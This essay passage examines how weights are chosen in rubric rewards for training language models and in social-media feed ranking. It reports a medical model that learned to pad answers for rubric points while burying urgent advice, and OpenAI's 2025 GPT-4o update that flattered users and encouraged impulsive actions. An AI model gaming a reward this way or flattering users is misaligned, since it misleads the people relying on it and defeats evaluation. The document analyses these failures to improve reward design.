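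Gunjal and colleagues compared this weighted sum with a method that has no numerical weights. The judge reads the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. In training runs with a seven-billion-parameter model, the single rating gave the best results overall. Training on it raised scores on a medical benchmark by up to 31% compared with training on ratings that the judge gave without a rubric. They concluded that fixed weights are easier to interpret and control but hard to tune, and can be brittle. With a single rating, the judge still decides how much each criterion counts, but nobody can see those weights or be sure that they stay the same from one prompt to the next.

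The medical benchmark was *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of 5,000 health conversations with an average of about 11 criteria each. Physicians wrote the criteria and gave each one between −10 and 10 points according to how much they thought it mattered. Borgohain and Mariathas found that when several physicians judged whether answers met a criterion, they split on 22.5% of cases. Some of the agreement in the other 77.5% would occur by chance. If two physicians each marked 80% of criteria as met at random, they would still agree 68% of the time. These judgements also do not show whether a second physician would have given each criterion the same number of points.

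Training on the physicians' rubrics brought no clear advantage. In a smaller experiment with single ratings, Gunjal and colleagues obtained HealthBench scores of 34.8% with physician-written rubrics and 35.9% with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers. When the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score was 32.0%. A good reference answer therefore seems to matter more than who writes the rubric.

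### How easy points make up for a serious omission

In a weighted sum, an answer can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. If answer A also included four short reminders about water, sleep, screens and a diary, it would gain 12 points and score 22/32 = 0.69. It would beat answer B, even though it would still omit which symptoms need urgent care. The reminders are also easier to produce than a correct list of warning signs, so the model is likely to learn to add them first during training.

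*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) reports that this happens in practice. The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on medical rubrics using the weighted sum, then measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

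Over three runs, training raised average coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. The trained model's reply to "My baby has a fever" was about 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. Two judge models given no rubric also picked the untrained model's medical answers more often, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%.

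The incentive was already visible when the experimenters edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

To find the cause, they changed one part of the training at a time.

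| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Scoring the criteria in groups instead of separately helped. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. ProRubric, the paper's own method, has a model rewrite the rubric as two to five such groups, which follow the phases of medical care. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels its points. Shorter answers and different weights did not help, and a KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

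Grouping also has a drawback. In the headache rubric, if the warning signs and the four reminders formed one group, answer A would get no points for the reminders. But answer B would also lose its points for the warning signs, because it lacks the reminders. The scores therefore depend heavily on which criteria the developers group together.

The controls show that how criteria are combined matters, but no version in the table recovered more than about 40% of the lost appropriateness. Some of the remaining loss probably comes from what the rubrics leave out. Mahmoud and colleagues reported a similar reversal earlier in 2026 and attributed it to such omissions. The medical rubrics had no criterion against burying the main advice under other material, and even ProRubric's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

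One result in the study counts against all these rewards. When the experimenters trained the same model to imitate the example answers that came with the rubrics, instead of using reinforcement learning, its appropriateness rose to 66.3 and its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. But its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was 59.5%, compared with 65.1% for ProRubric and 65.2% for the untrained model.

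The effect also varied by subject. Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The study does not explain the improvement in writing.

### Gates and dependencies

A gate is a stricter remedy, similar to rewarding brevity only when an answer is correct. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use one for questions about images. An answer scores zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so meeting additional criteria can never make up for failing an essential one. Otherwise it gets the usual weighted sum. Across 15 benchmarks, their method scored on average 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training that checked only the final answer, depending on the training data. But it also changed how the judge checks each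 criterion, so the comparison does not show how much the gate contributed.

Gates did worse in two direct comparisons. In *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three models trained with a gate scored on average 3.3 to 4.3 points lower than the same models trained with an equally weighted sum. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of about 2.5 points for two models. The likely reason is that a gate magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a rubric has three essential criteria and the judge recognises each one 90% of the time when an answer meets it. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a gate gives a perfect answer no reward 27% of the time.

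Lv and colleagues propose a softer rule for criteria that depend on one another. Credit for using evidence well, for example, should shrink if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for omitting a medical caveat should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. A language model maps these dependencies for each rubric in advance. During training, the judge gives each criterion a score between 0 and 1, which the method treats as the probability that the criterion is met. It then multiplies the score of a dependent criterion by

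q + (1 − q)λ

where q is the probability that the condition holds and λ is the share of credit that remains if it does not. The team set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 when the criterion is irrelevant without its condition. Suppose the judge gives "uses evidence well" 0.9 but gives "states the facts correctly" only 0.1. With a strong prerequisite, the score for evidence falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25.

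Across medical, writing and legal benchmarks, the method raised one model's average score from 66.4 to 72.6 and another's from 66.6 to 73.9, compared with the plain weighted sum. The structure of the dependencies mattered, because randomly rearranging them gave slightly worse results than the plain sum. But writing each condition into the criterion's text and keeping the plain sum produced more than half of the improvement, so much of the problem lay in how the criteria were worded.

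The rule also removes some credit that answers deserve. When human annotators confirmed that the condition held, the rule kept 65% of the dependent credit, while a hard gate kept 23%.

### Moving weight to what the policy still fails

Huang and colleagues multiply each weight by (1 − P)², where P measures how fully the policy's current answers meet the criterion, with the best answers counting most. This keeps training from focusing on criteria that the policy has already mastered. They then rescale the weights to keep the total the same. If fluency and following the user's main instruction start with equal weights and have P values of 0.9 and 0.4, their factors are 0.01 and 0.36, so following the instruction gets 97% of their combined weight.

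This raised average scores on six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed weights. The starting weights made little difference. Models trained with equal fixed weights had average scores within a point of those trained with importance weights predicted by GPT-4o.

A criterion may remain unmet because it is hard, because it is trivial and answers rarely mention it, or because the judge misreads it. Only the first reason may justify more weight. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) limits the risk of adding weight for the wrong reason by sorting criteria into four classes: nice to have, should have, must have, and dangerous errors. The method gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average, but a "nice to have" criterion can never outweigh a comparable "must have" one. People can therefore fix the order of importance and leave the exact weights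 to training.

The resulting weights reflect what the policy needed to learn at a particular time. When Fan and Yoon trained a new model with the final version of a medical rubric from the start, it achieved only 5% of the full method's improvement on a hard subset of HealthBench and 21% on a dental-imaging benchmark. Each result comes from a single training run, but they suggest that developers should not treat adapted weights as a measure of what matters.

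### Why the written weight is not the effective weight

A criterion influences training only if the judge scores answers that meet it differently from answers that do not. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, express this as

effective weight = written weight × (average score when met − average score when unmet)

Suppose a judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1. For the warning signs, it gives an average of 0.9 to answers that list them properly and 0.7 to answers that mention only "other symptoms". For the advice to drink water, which is easy to spot, the averages are 0.95 for answers that include it and 0.05 for answers that don't. Multiplying each criterion's weight by the gap between its averages gives an effective weight of 10 × 0.2 = 2 for the warning signs and 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 for the water advice. The warning signs therefore count for less than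 the water advice in training, even though their weight in the rubric is more than three times as large.

Even a judge that gives only yes-or-no marks can have a small average gap between its scores for answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had a model delete everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. On these answers, deleting the required content therefore lowered the score by an average of only 18% or 30% of the criterion's points, so a written weight of 10 had the effect of a weight of about 2 or 3.

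Fan and colleagues measured the gaps for Mistral-7B, a small model used as a judge, on a dataset that records which criteria each answer actually meets. The judge's score was its confidence in "yes" over "no", on a logarithmic scale. The gap averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9, so equal written weights often produced clearly unequal effective weights.

The researchers used the true labels to rescale each criterion's scores so that all the gaps were equal. This usually made the rankings worse, and improved them in only one of six comparisons. For the raw scores, the share of answer groups in the correct order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another.

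Rescaling fails because it also magnifies noise, as normalising each reward separately does. Widening a gap from 0.2 to 1 makes the judge's random errors five times as large. A wide gap may also mean that the judge can assess the criterion reliably. Developers must therefore choose between effective weights that distort the intended priorities and corrected weights that add noise.

The researchers' own method limits extreme scores instead. For each group of answers, it estimates typical low and high scores and moves any score outside this range to the nearest end. On the first dataset, this raised the share of correctly ordered groups from 75.3% to 77.2%. Training with it gave an average of 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 for training with raw scores and 43.3 for the untrained model. The method stops one extreme score from deciding the result, but it does not make the effective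 weights match the written ones.

Fan and colleagues also compared equal weights with the importance weights supplied with the first dataset. The supplied weights ranked answers worse in four of ten settings, better in four and the same in two. This is weak evidence against the supplied weights, because the study defined the correct order by the number of criteria met. If one answer lists the warning signs and another gives two reminders, a weight of 10 on the warning signs puts the first answer ahead, and the test counts that as an error.

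### Testing the points themselves

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from other judge models. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to reward the medical policies during training and to score them on HealthBench, so a policy that exploited the judge's mistakes could have raised both its reward and its HealthBench score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used different models for training and evaluation, and physicians wrote the evaluation criteria, but a model still judged whether each answer met them. As the studies of human raters showed, agreement with a panel's majority labels does not by itself establish that a judge is sound.

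Some tests don't depend on a judge. Fan and Yoon improved accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers. Such a test can show whether training has damaged a model's knowledge, but not whether a list of warning signs should be worth 10 points in the rubric.

Lv and colleagues came closest to independent validation. They asked people to compare 250 pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced each answer. Excluding ties, people preferred the answers from dependency-aware training in 72.9% of cases. But these people judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the medical or legal content was right. Both methods also used the same rubric points, so the comparison could not show whether those points were well chosen.

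Supporters of rubrics can reply that people can at least inspect the points. A clinician who reads the headache rubric can see that the four reminders together are worth more than the warning signs, and can correct this before training. Nobody can find such a mistake by reading the parameters of an ordinary reward model. Developers can also edit sample answers and see how the reward changes, as in the September study, which would reveal some differences between written and effective weights. These checks are a good reason to prefer rubrics to a less transparent reward, but they only help if somebody does them and has a basis for choosing better weights.

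Hand-picked weights such as 5 and 10 may be more precise than the judgements behind them, because a physician may be sure only of the criteria's order of importance. How much this matters depends on the answers being compared. In the headache rubric, answer B beats answer A whenever the warning signs are worth more than 4 points, so choosing 5 or 10 makes no difference. But B beats the version of A with four reminders only if the warning signs are worth more than 16. Developers could find such thresholds for every rubric and ask physicians about the weights that change a ranking.

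Physicians who did not write the rubric could test its points by comparing whole answers without seeing the rubric. The most useful pairs would set one important criterion against several minor ones with nearly the same total. For example, one answer might list the warning signs, worth 10 points, and another might give three of the reminders, worth 9 in total. If the points are right, physicians should find the two answers about equally good. If nearly all of them choose the warning signs, 10 is too low, and if they split into two groups with firm, opposing preferences, no single number represents them all. Developers could then train one policy with the original points and another with the revised ones, and have clinicians judge both without knowing which is which. Developers would also have to follow up with users and record whether those who needed urgent care sought it, because clinicians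 can't judge such effects from the text.

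## Weights in deployed recommender systems and chat assistants

Companies that run social networks and chat assistants can see how millions of people respond when the weights change, which a panel of clinicians or a judge model cannot show. Outsiders see much less of this, and most of their evidence comes from leaked documents, published code and one company's account of an update that went wrong.

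### How a feed ranks posts

To fill a feed, a recommender system gathers candidate posts and predicts how the user will react to each one. A model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability of a click, a like, a reply and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

Posts with the highest scores go to the top. Some weights are negative, such as the one on the probability that the user will report the post. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, cite a formula of this kind, from leaked TikTok documents, that combines likes, comments, plays and playing time.

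The predictions are easy to check, because the company soon learns whether the user clicked. But logs don't record how much a click or a reply was worth to the user, so employees have to judge that when they set the weights. They usually rely on A/B tests (experiments that show different versions to randomly chosen groups of users), user surveys and their own sense of what matters. Trying every combination of weights on live users would be impractical.

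### Facebook's weights from 2017 to 2020

Much of what outsiders know about Facebook's weights comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. Nieman Lab (2021) summarises a *Washington Post* report on them. From 2017, Facebook's ranking gave emoji reactions such as "love", "wow", "sad" and "angry" five times the weight of a like. The company reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so shows a stronger emotional response. Even if it does, that doesn't show that the user wants to see similar posts. One employee asked whether the change would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones.

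In late 2017, Facebook users were commenting, liking and resharing less. Facebook responded with a new metric called "meaningful social interactions", which gave points to each type of interaction. Metz reports the scale for the first half of 2018 in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
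| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or parts of words. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Before this multiplication, a significant comment earned as many points as 30 likes, whether the commenter was congratulating the author or insulting another commenter.

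The team built the first version in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments to predict how many new posts people would write. The two methods measure different things, since a hurtful comment might provoke its recipient into posting again, which would count in its favour in the experiments but not in the surveys.

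The surveys were also an incomplete reference. Jenna Burrell, of the non-profit institute Data & Society, observed that the internal note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The answers didn't determine every weight either. Many users put little value on having their posts reshared, but a plain reshare still earned five points.

The change succeeded by most of the company's own measures, with social interactions, daily use, revenue and time spent on the feed all rising during 2018. But the effect varied by country. In April 2018, staff found that the metric was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook was combining it with more video in 11 countries. Reactions also meant different things in different places. In Myanmar, according to a 2019 note, people took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult, yet it counted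 as much as a "love".

Other internal warnings concerned what the weights encouraged people to publish. In November 2018, a researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. The comments may not have caused the clicks, because a provocative article could attract both. In April 2019, staff recorded complaints from political parties in several European countries that the new metric rewarded provocative posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, though parties can have other reasons to attack their rivals more. The same year, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news.

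Facebook also tried to push harmful posts down the feed by halving their scores. But Nieman Lab notes that a few posts scored as high as a billion. If one post scored a billion and the next scored 10 million, halving the first score would still leave it 50 times as high as the second.

In December 2019, Facebook still gave all emoji reactions equal weight. By September 2020, it had cut "angry" to 1.5 points and planned to reduce it to zero around 1 October. Public relations played some part in choosing the new weight. Metz quotes an internal proposal from July in which staff had consulted the communications team on whether 0 or 0.5 was "more externally defendable".

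Once the weight was zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their level of activity stayed the same. If so, the earlier weight was not needed to keep users active, and Facebook had been operating below its Pareto front, since it could reduce harm without losing engagement.

This is the most direct evidence in the case, but it may not isolate the effect of the "angry" weight, because the planned October revision also changed the weights of other reactions and filtered out deleted and single-character comments. A before-and-after comparison could not separate the effects of these changes. A randomised test of the "angry" weight alone could isolate its effect, but neither Nieman Lab nor Metz reports one.

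A Facebook spokeswoman defended the 2018 metric to CNN, saying it was not a "sea change" because the company already considered likes, comments and shares. She said Facebook had based the metric on a significant amount of research, had tested it three times on subsets of users before launch, and continually updated the formula. Dani Lever, a spokesperson, told the *Washington Post* that Facebook was working to reduce content that creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

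### Weighting a signal by its value and its noise

Milli and colleagues propose a rule that could narrow the search for weights. They model one user and two items, one of which the user would value more on reflection. The system predicts several behaviours for each item and ranks the items by a weighted sum of these predictions. The user benefits when the better item comes first.

Two properties of each predicted behaviour matter to the user. Value-faithfulness, F, is how much higher the prediction is, on average, for the better item than for the worse one. Variance, V, is how much the prediction would change if the model were trained on a different sample of data. Clicks are common, so a model can predict them precisely, but people click on good and bad items alike. Answers to a survey question such as "Was this worth your time?" may separate the items better, but the model has far fewer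 answers to learn from.

The best weight for the user on behaviour j is proportional to

Fⱼ / Vⱼ

This follows from the better item's lead over the worse one. The lead averages w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …, and its variance is 2(w₁²V₁ + w₂²V₂ + …), because each item's predictions have their own errors. Slightly raising the weight on behaviour j increases the average lead in proportion to Fⱼ and the variance in proportion to wⱼVⱼ. At the best weights, the gain in average lead for a given increase in variance is the same for every behaviour. Fⱼ/(wⱼVⱼ) is therefore the same for all of them, so wⱼ is proportional to Fⱼ/Vⱼ.

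Suppose a survey signal has a faithfulness of 0.8 and a variance of 0.4, while a click signal has a faithfulness of 0.3 and a variance of 0.05. The ratios of faithfulness to variance are 2 and 6, so the survey gets a weight of 0.25 and clicks get 0.75. The table compares these weights with some others, under the model's assumption that the errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Weight on survey | Weight on clicks | Better item comes first |
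|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 81% |
| 0 | 1 | 83% |
| 0.73 | 0.27 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 90% |

Weighting the signals by faithfulness alone (third row) does only slightly better than using clicks and ignoring the survey. If the company collected enough survey answers to cut the survey's variance from 0.4 to 0.1, its best weight would rise from 0.25 to 0.57, even though users' values had not changed. A weight chosen by this rule therefore reflects the amount of data as well as the importance of the signal.

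The rule also adjusts each weight to the scale of the predictions. If all the survey predictions double, their faithfulness doubles and their variance quadruples, so the best weight halves and the survey contributes as much to the score as before.

According to Milli and colleagues, Netflix came to rely more on what people watch and less on their ratings, because viewing data are more plentiful. YouTube, by contrast, gave less emphasis to views and more to explicit signals such as likes and dislikes, to discourage misleading video titles. In terms of this framework, Netflix was responding to noise and YouTube to manipulation by the people who make the videos.

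### A test on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues tested their rule on a dataset of about 70 million web addresses that people shared on Facebook from 2017 to 2022. It gives counts of six reactions to each link (like, love, haha, wow, sorry and angry), with random noise added to protect users' privacy. The test used data from 2017 and considered only links with at least 100,000 views in a month. The researchers estimated weights from one month's data, used them to rank the next month's links, and compared three sets:

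- Facebook's reported weights, with each emoji reaction worth five likes
- weights proportional to faithfulness alone
- weights proportional to faithfulness divided by variance

Weights based on faithfulness alone were highest for "love" and "like". Dividing by variance shifted the emphasis to "love" and "wow". The links ranked highest by these weights had the greatest total value to users, by the researchers' measure. They also included less misinformation, according to Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from websites that experts rated higher for qualities such as accuracy and transparency.

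The definition of value is the weak point. The researchers had no survey answers, so they counted one "love" as one unit of value and valued every other reaction by its correlation with "love". They call this approach illustrative and suggest that a platform could use surveys instead. A reader who reacts angrily to a report of corruption may be glad to have learned about it, but this measure would probably give that reaction little value. The correlations also use raw counts. A link that more people see collects more reactions of every kind, so part of each correlation may reflect popularity.

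The two alternatives beat Facebook's weights on this measure partly because they use the same kind of correlations that define value. Beating the weights based on faithfulness alone is more informative, since those would be the best possible if the predictions had no noise. The results for misinformation and website quality are the strongest evidence, because neither was part of the definition of value.

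The test was still easier than ranking in a live system. It used estimates of reactions from the same month as the links, which a live system would not yet have, and it put the links in the same order for every user. No user saw the resulting feeds, so the study can't show whether people would have reacted differently to them. Facebook's full formula also included many other behaviours.

### When producers respond to the weights

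Authors and publishers adapt to whatever the ranking rewards. In the model by Milli and colleagues, each producer can raise the probability of a behaviour without improving the item, for example by writing a misleading headline to attract clicks. The cost grows with the square of the effort, and some behaviours are harder to manipulate than others. When neither producer can gain by changing tactics, each one's effort on a behaviour is proportional to

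weight / difficulty of manipulation

Suppose survey answers are four times as hard to manipulate as clicks. With weights of 0.25 on the survey and 0.75 on clicks, producers put 12 times as much effort into clicks as into the survey. Both producers make the same effort, so it cancels out, and the better item still comes first 90% of the time. The best weights for the user therefore don't change.

Producers, however, have wasted their effort and would be better off with more weight on the survey. Putting all the weight there would cut this wasted effort by about 86%, but the better item would then come first only 81% of the time. A platform that cares about both users and producers has to decide how much accuracy to give up to spare producers this effort.

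Producers have the most reason to manipulate their items when predictions are moderately noisy. If predictions are very noisy, chance mostly decides the ranking, so producers gain little from manipulation. They also gain little when predictions are very precise, because a small amount of effort is unlikely to close the gap between items.

The cancellation assumes that both producers face the same costs and that their effort doesn't change the value of the items. The complaints from European parties suggest that the second assumption can fail. If a party replaces posts about policy with attacks on its opponents, changing the ranking can't show users the policy posts it didn't write.

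An ordinary A/B test may miss how publishers respond to new weights. If a company tries the weights on 1% of users, publishers still reach the other 99% under the old weights and have little reason to change what they produce. Facebook's tests before the 2018 launch used subsets of users, so the results could have looked good even if the full launch later encouraged more negative posts. Milli and colleagues explain that tests on producers are difficult to run alongside tests on users, and suggest that platforms also monitor indirect signs such as the quality of recommended websites.

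### X's published weights

Twitter (now X) published the weights for ten predicted behaviours in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute said that platforms often change such weights, and that Twitter had already updated its weights once since publishing them.

The company's next major release, in January 2026, revealed less about the weights. The code predicted 15 actions, including likes, replies, blocks and reports, but did not include the numerical weights (PPC Land, 2026). The documentation for the May release again gave the formula and the list of actions without any values (X, 2026). Readers could tell that a predicted block counted against a post, but not whether it outweighed a predicted like.

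X's August release did include the weights. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the code contains the parameters used to weight different signals. Antipov (2026) dates the release to 13 August in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian title meaning "Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like".

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author examined the August code with the help of AI, explains why such comparisons mislead. The weights multiply the probability that a particular user will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it, so rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect. The following example applies the blog post's weights to invented probabilities for two posts, the second more provocative than the first.

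| Predicted action | Weight | Post 1: probability | Post 1: contribution | Post 2: probability | Post 2: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| Total | | | 0.097 | | 0.083 |

Copying the link has 40 times the weight of a like, but adds less than half as much to the first post's score. The predicted risk of a report puts the second post behind the first, even though that risk is only one in 2,000. The formula doesn't subtract 234 points when somebody actually files a report. The popular claim that one report cancels out 468 likes is based on dividing the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5.

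The weighted sum alone doesn't determine the final order either. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the system then reduces the scores of additional posts by the same author, to 62.5% for the second and 43.75% for the third. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow by 0.75. When the user and the author of an original post follow each other, the weight on replies rises from 5 to 20. These adjustments are further judgements about what a good feed contains. Although X said in May that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and most heuristics, people still have to choose such numbers or a procedure for setting them.

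Publishing the weights also doesn't explain the prediction model. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media institute Leibniz-HBI, the institute's researcher Gregor Wiedemann says of the January release that political bias can now be in the trained model instead of the visible code. If the model has learned that insults attract replies, a positive weight on replies will favour insulting posts even if nothing in the code refers to insults. Wiedemann argues that this benefits populist and right-wing accounts on X. His comment is an expert opinion, not a measurement of what X's model does.

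Outsiders can use the August code to study part of this question. An X executive told TechCrunch that people can run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. Researchers could change one weight and see which posts move up, but they would not learn how users or authors would respond. Commenters on Slashdot objected that nobody outside the company can confirm that the published code matches the version in use.

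### Letting users change the ranking

When users disagree about what a feed should favour, a platform can let each of them adjust it. Meta offers "Show more" and "Show less" buttons on Facebook, which temporarily raise or lower the ranking score of a post and others like it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Twitter's 2023 formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as "not interested in this tweet", so users could improve their feeds by marking unwanted posts. The institute considered this useful but would have preferred more explicit controls.

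*Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets people see how it ranks posts and change the result. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University developed MySky, and anyone with a Bluesky account can try it.

Like separate policies for different groups, such controls suit choices that mainly affect the person who makes them, but not settings that encourage authors to attack other people. Controls also provide a more direct reference than clicks, because users say what they want and the company doesn't have to infer it. But whoever designs the tool still chooses the default settings and which qualities users can adjust.

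A platform could test these controls by offering them to a random group, comparing that group's satisfaction some weeks later with that of a group without them, and checking whether users keep their settings. Counting how many people use the controls is not enough. The platform would also have to give them to enough people for producers to notice, or the test would miss how producers respond, as an ordinary A/B test does.

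### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In chat assistants, similar feedback changes how the model writes rather than the order of existing posts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

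OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

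The update also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Separate tests can miss a combined effect. Suppose the primary reward puts a candid answer 0.20 points ahead of a flattering one, and a new feedback term and another change each favour the flattering answer by 0.12. The candid answer still leads by 0.08 with either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.04 with both.

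Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The company launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test could not provide an independent check on the new reward, because it used much the same proxy as training. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings will also look better in a test that counts them, even though it has over-optimised the proxy. The ratings also miss delayed effects, such as when a user later regrets an impulsive decision that the model encouraged.

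OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planning an optional early trial for some users. It also promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. This promise replaces a trade-off with a minimum standard. In April, good user ratings outweighed the testers' doubts, but under the new rule such doubts can be enough to stop a release.

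The episode shows how a company decides when its measurements conflict and how soon users can notice a change in behaviour, neither of which a laboratory experiment can reproduce. But the explanation of the cause comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment. The account gives no reward weights and no ablation, which would compare versions of the model that each leave out one change. Han and colleagues came closer to such a test when they compared different weights on heart reactions at Meta.

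A similar comparison for GPT-4o would start with the full April update and remove the feedback reward, the memory changes and the new data one at a time. If only the version without the feedback reward stopped flattering users, that reward would be the likely cause. If removing any one of the three changes stopped the flattery, the cause would be their combination. OpenAI would need to test all eight combinations to measure every interaction among the changes, and further versions to find out how much weight on user feedback is safe.
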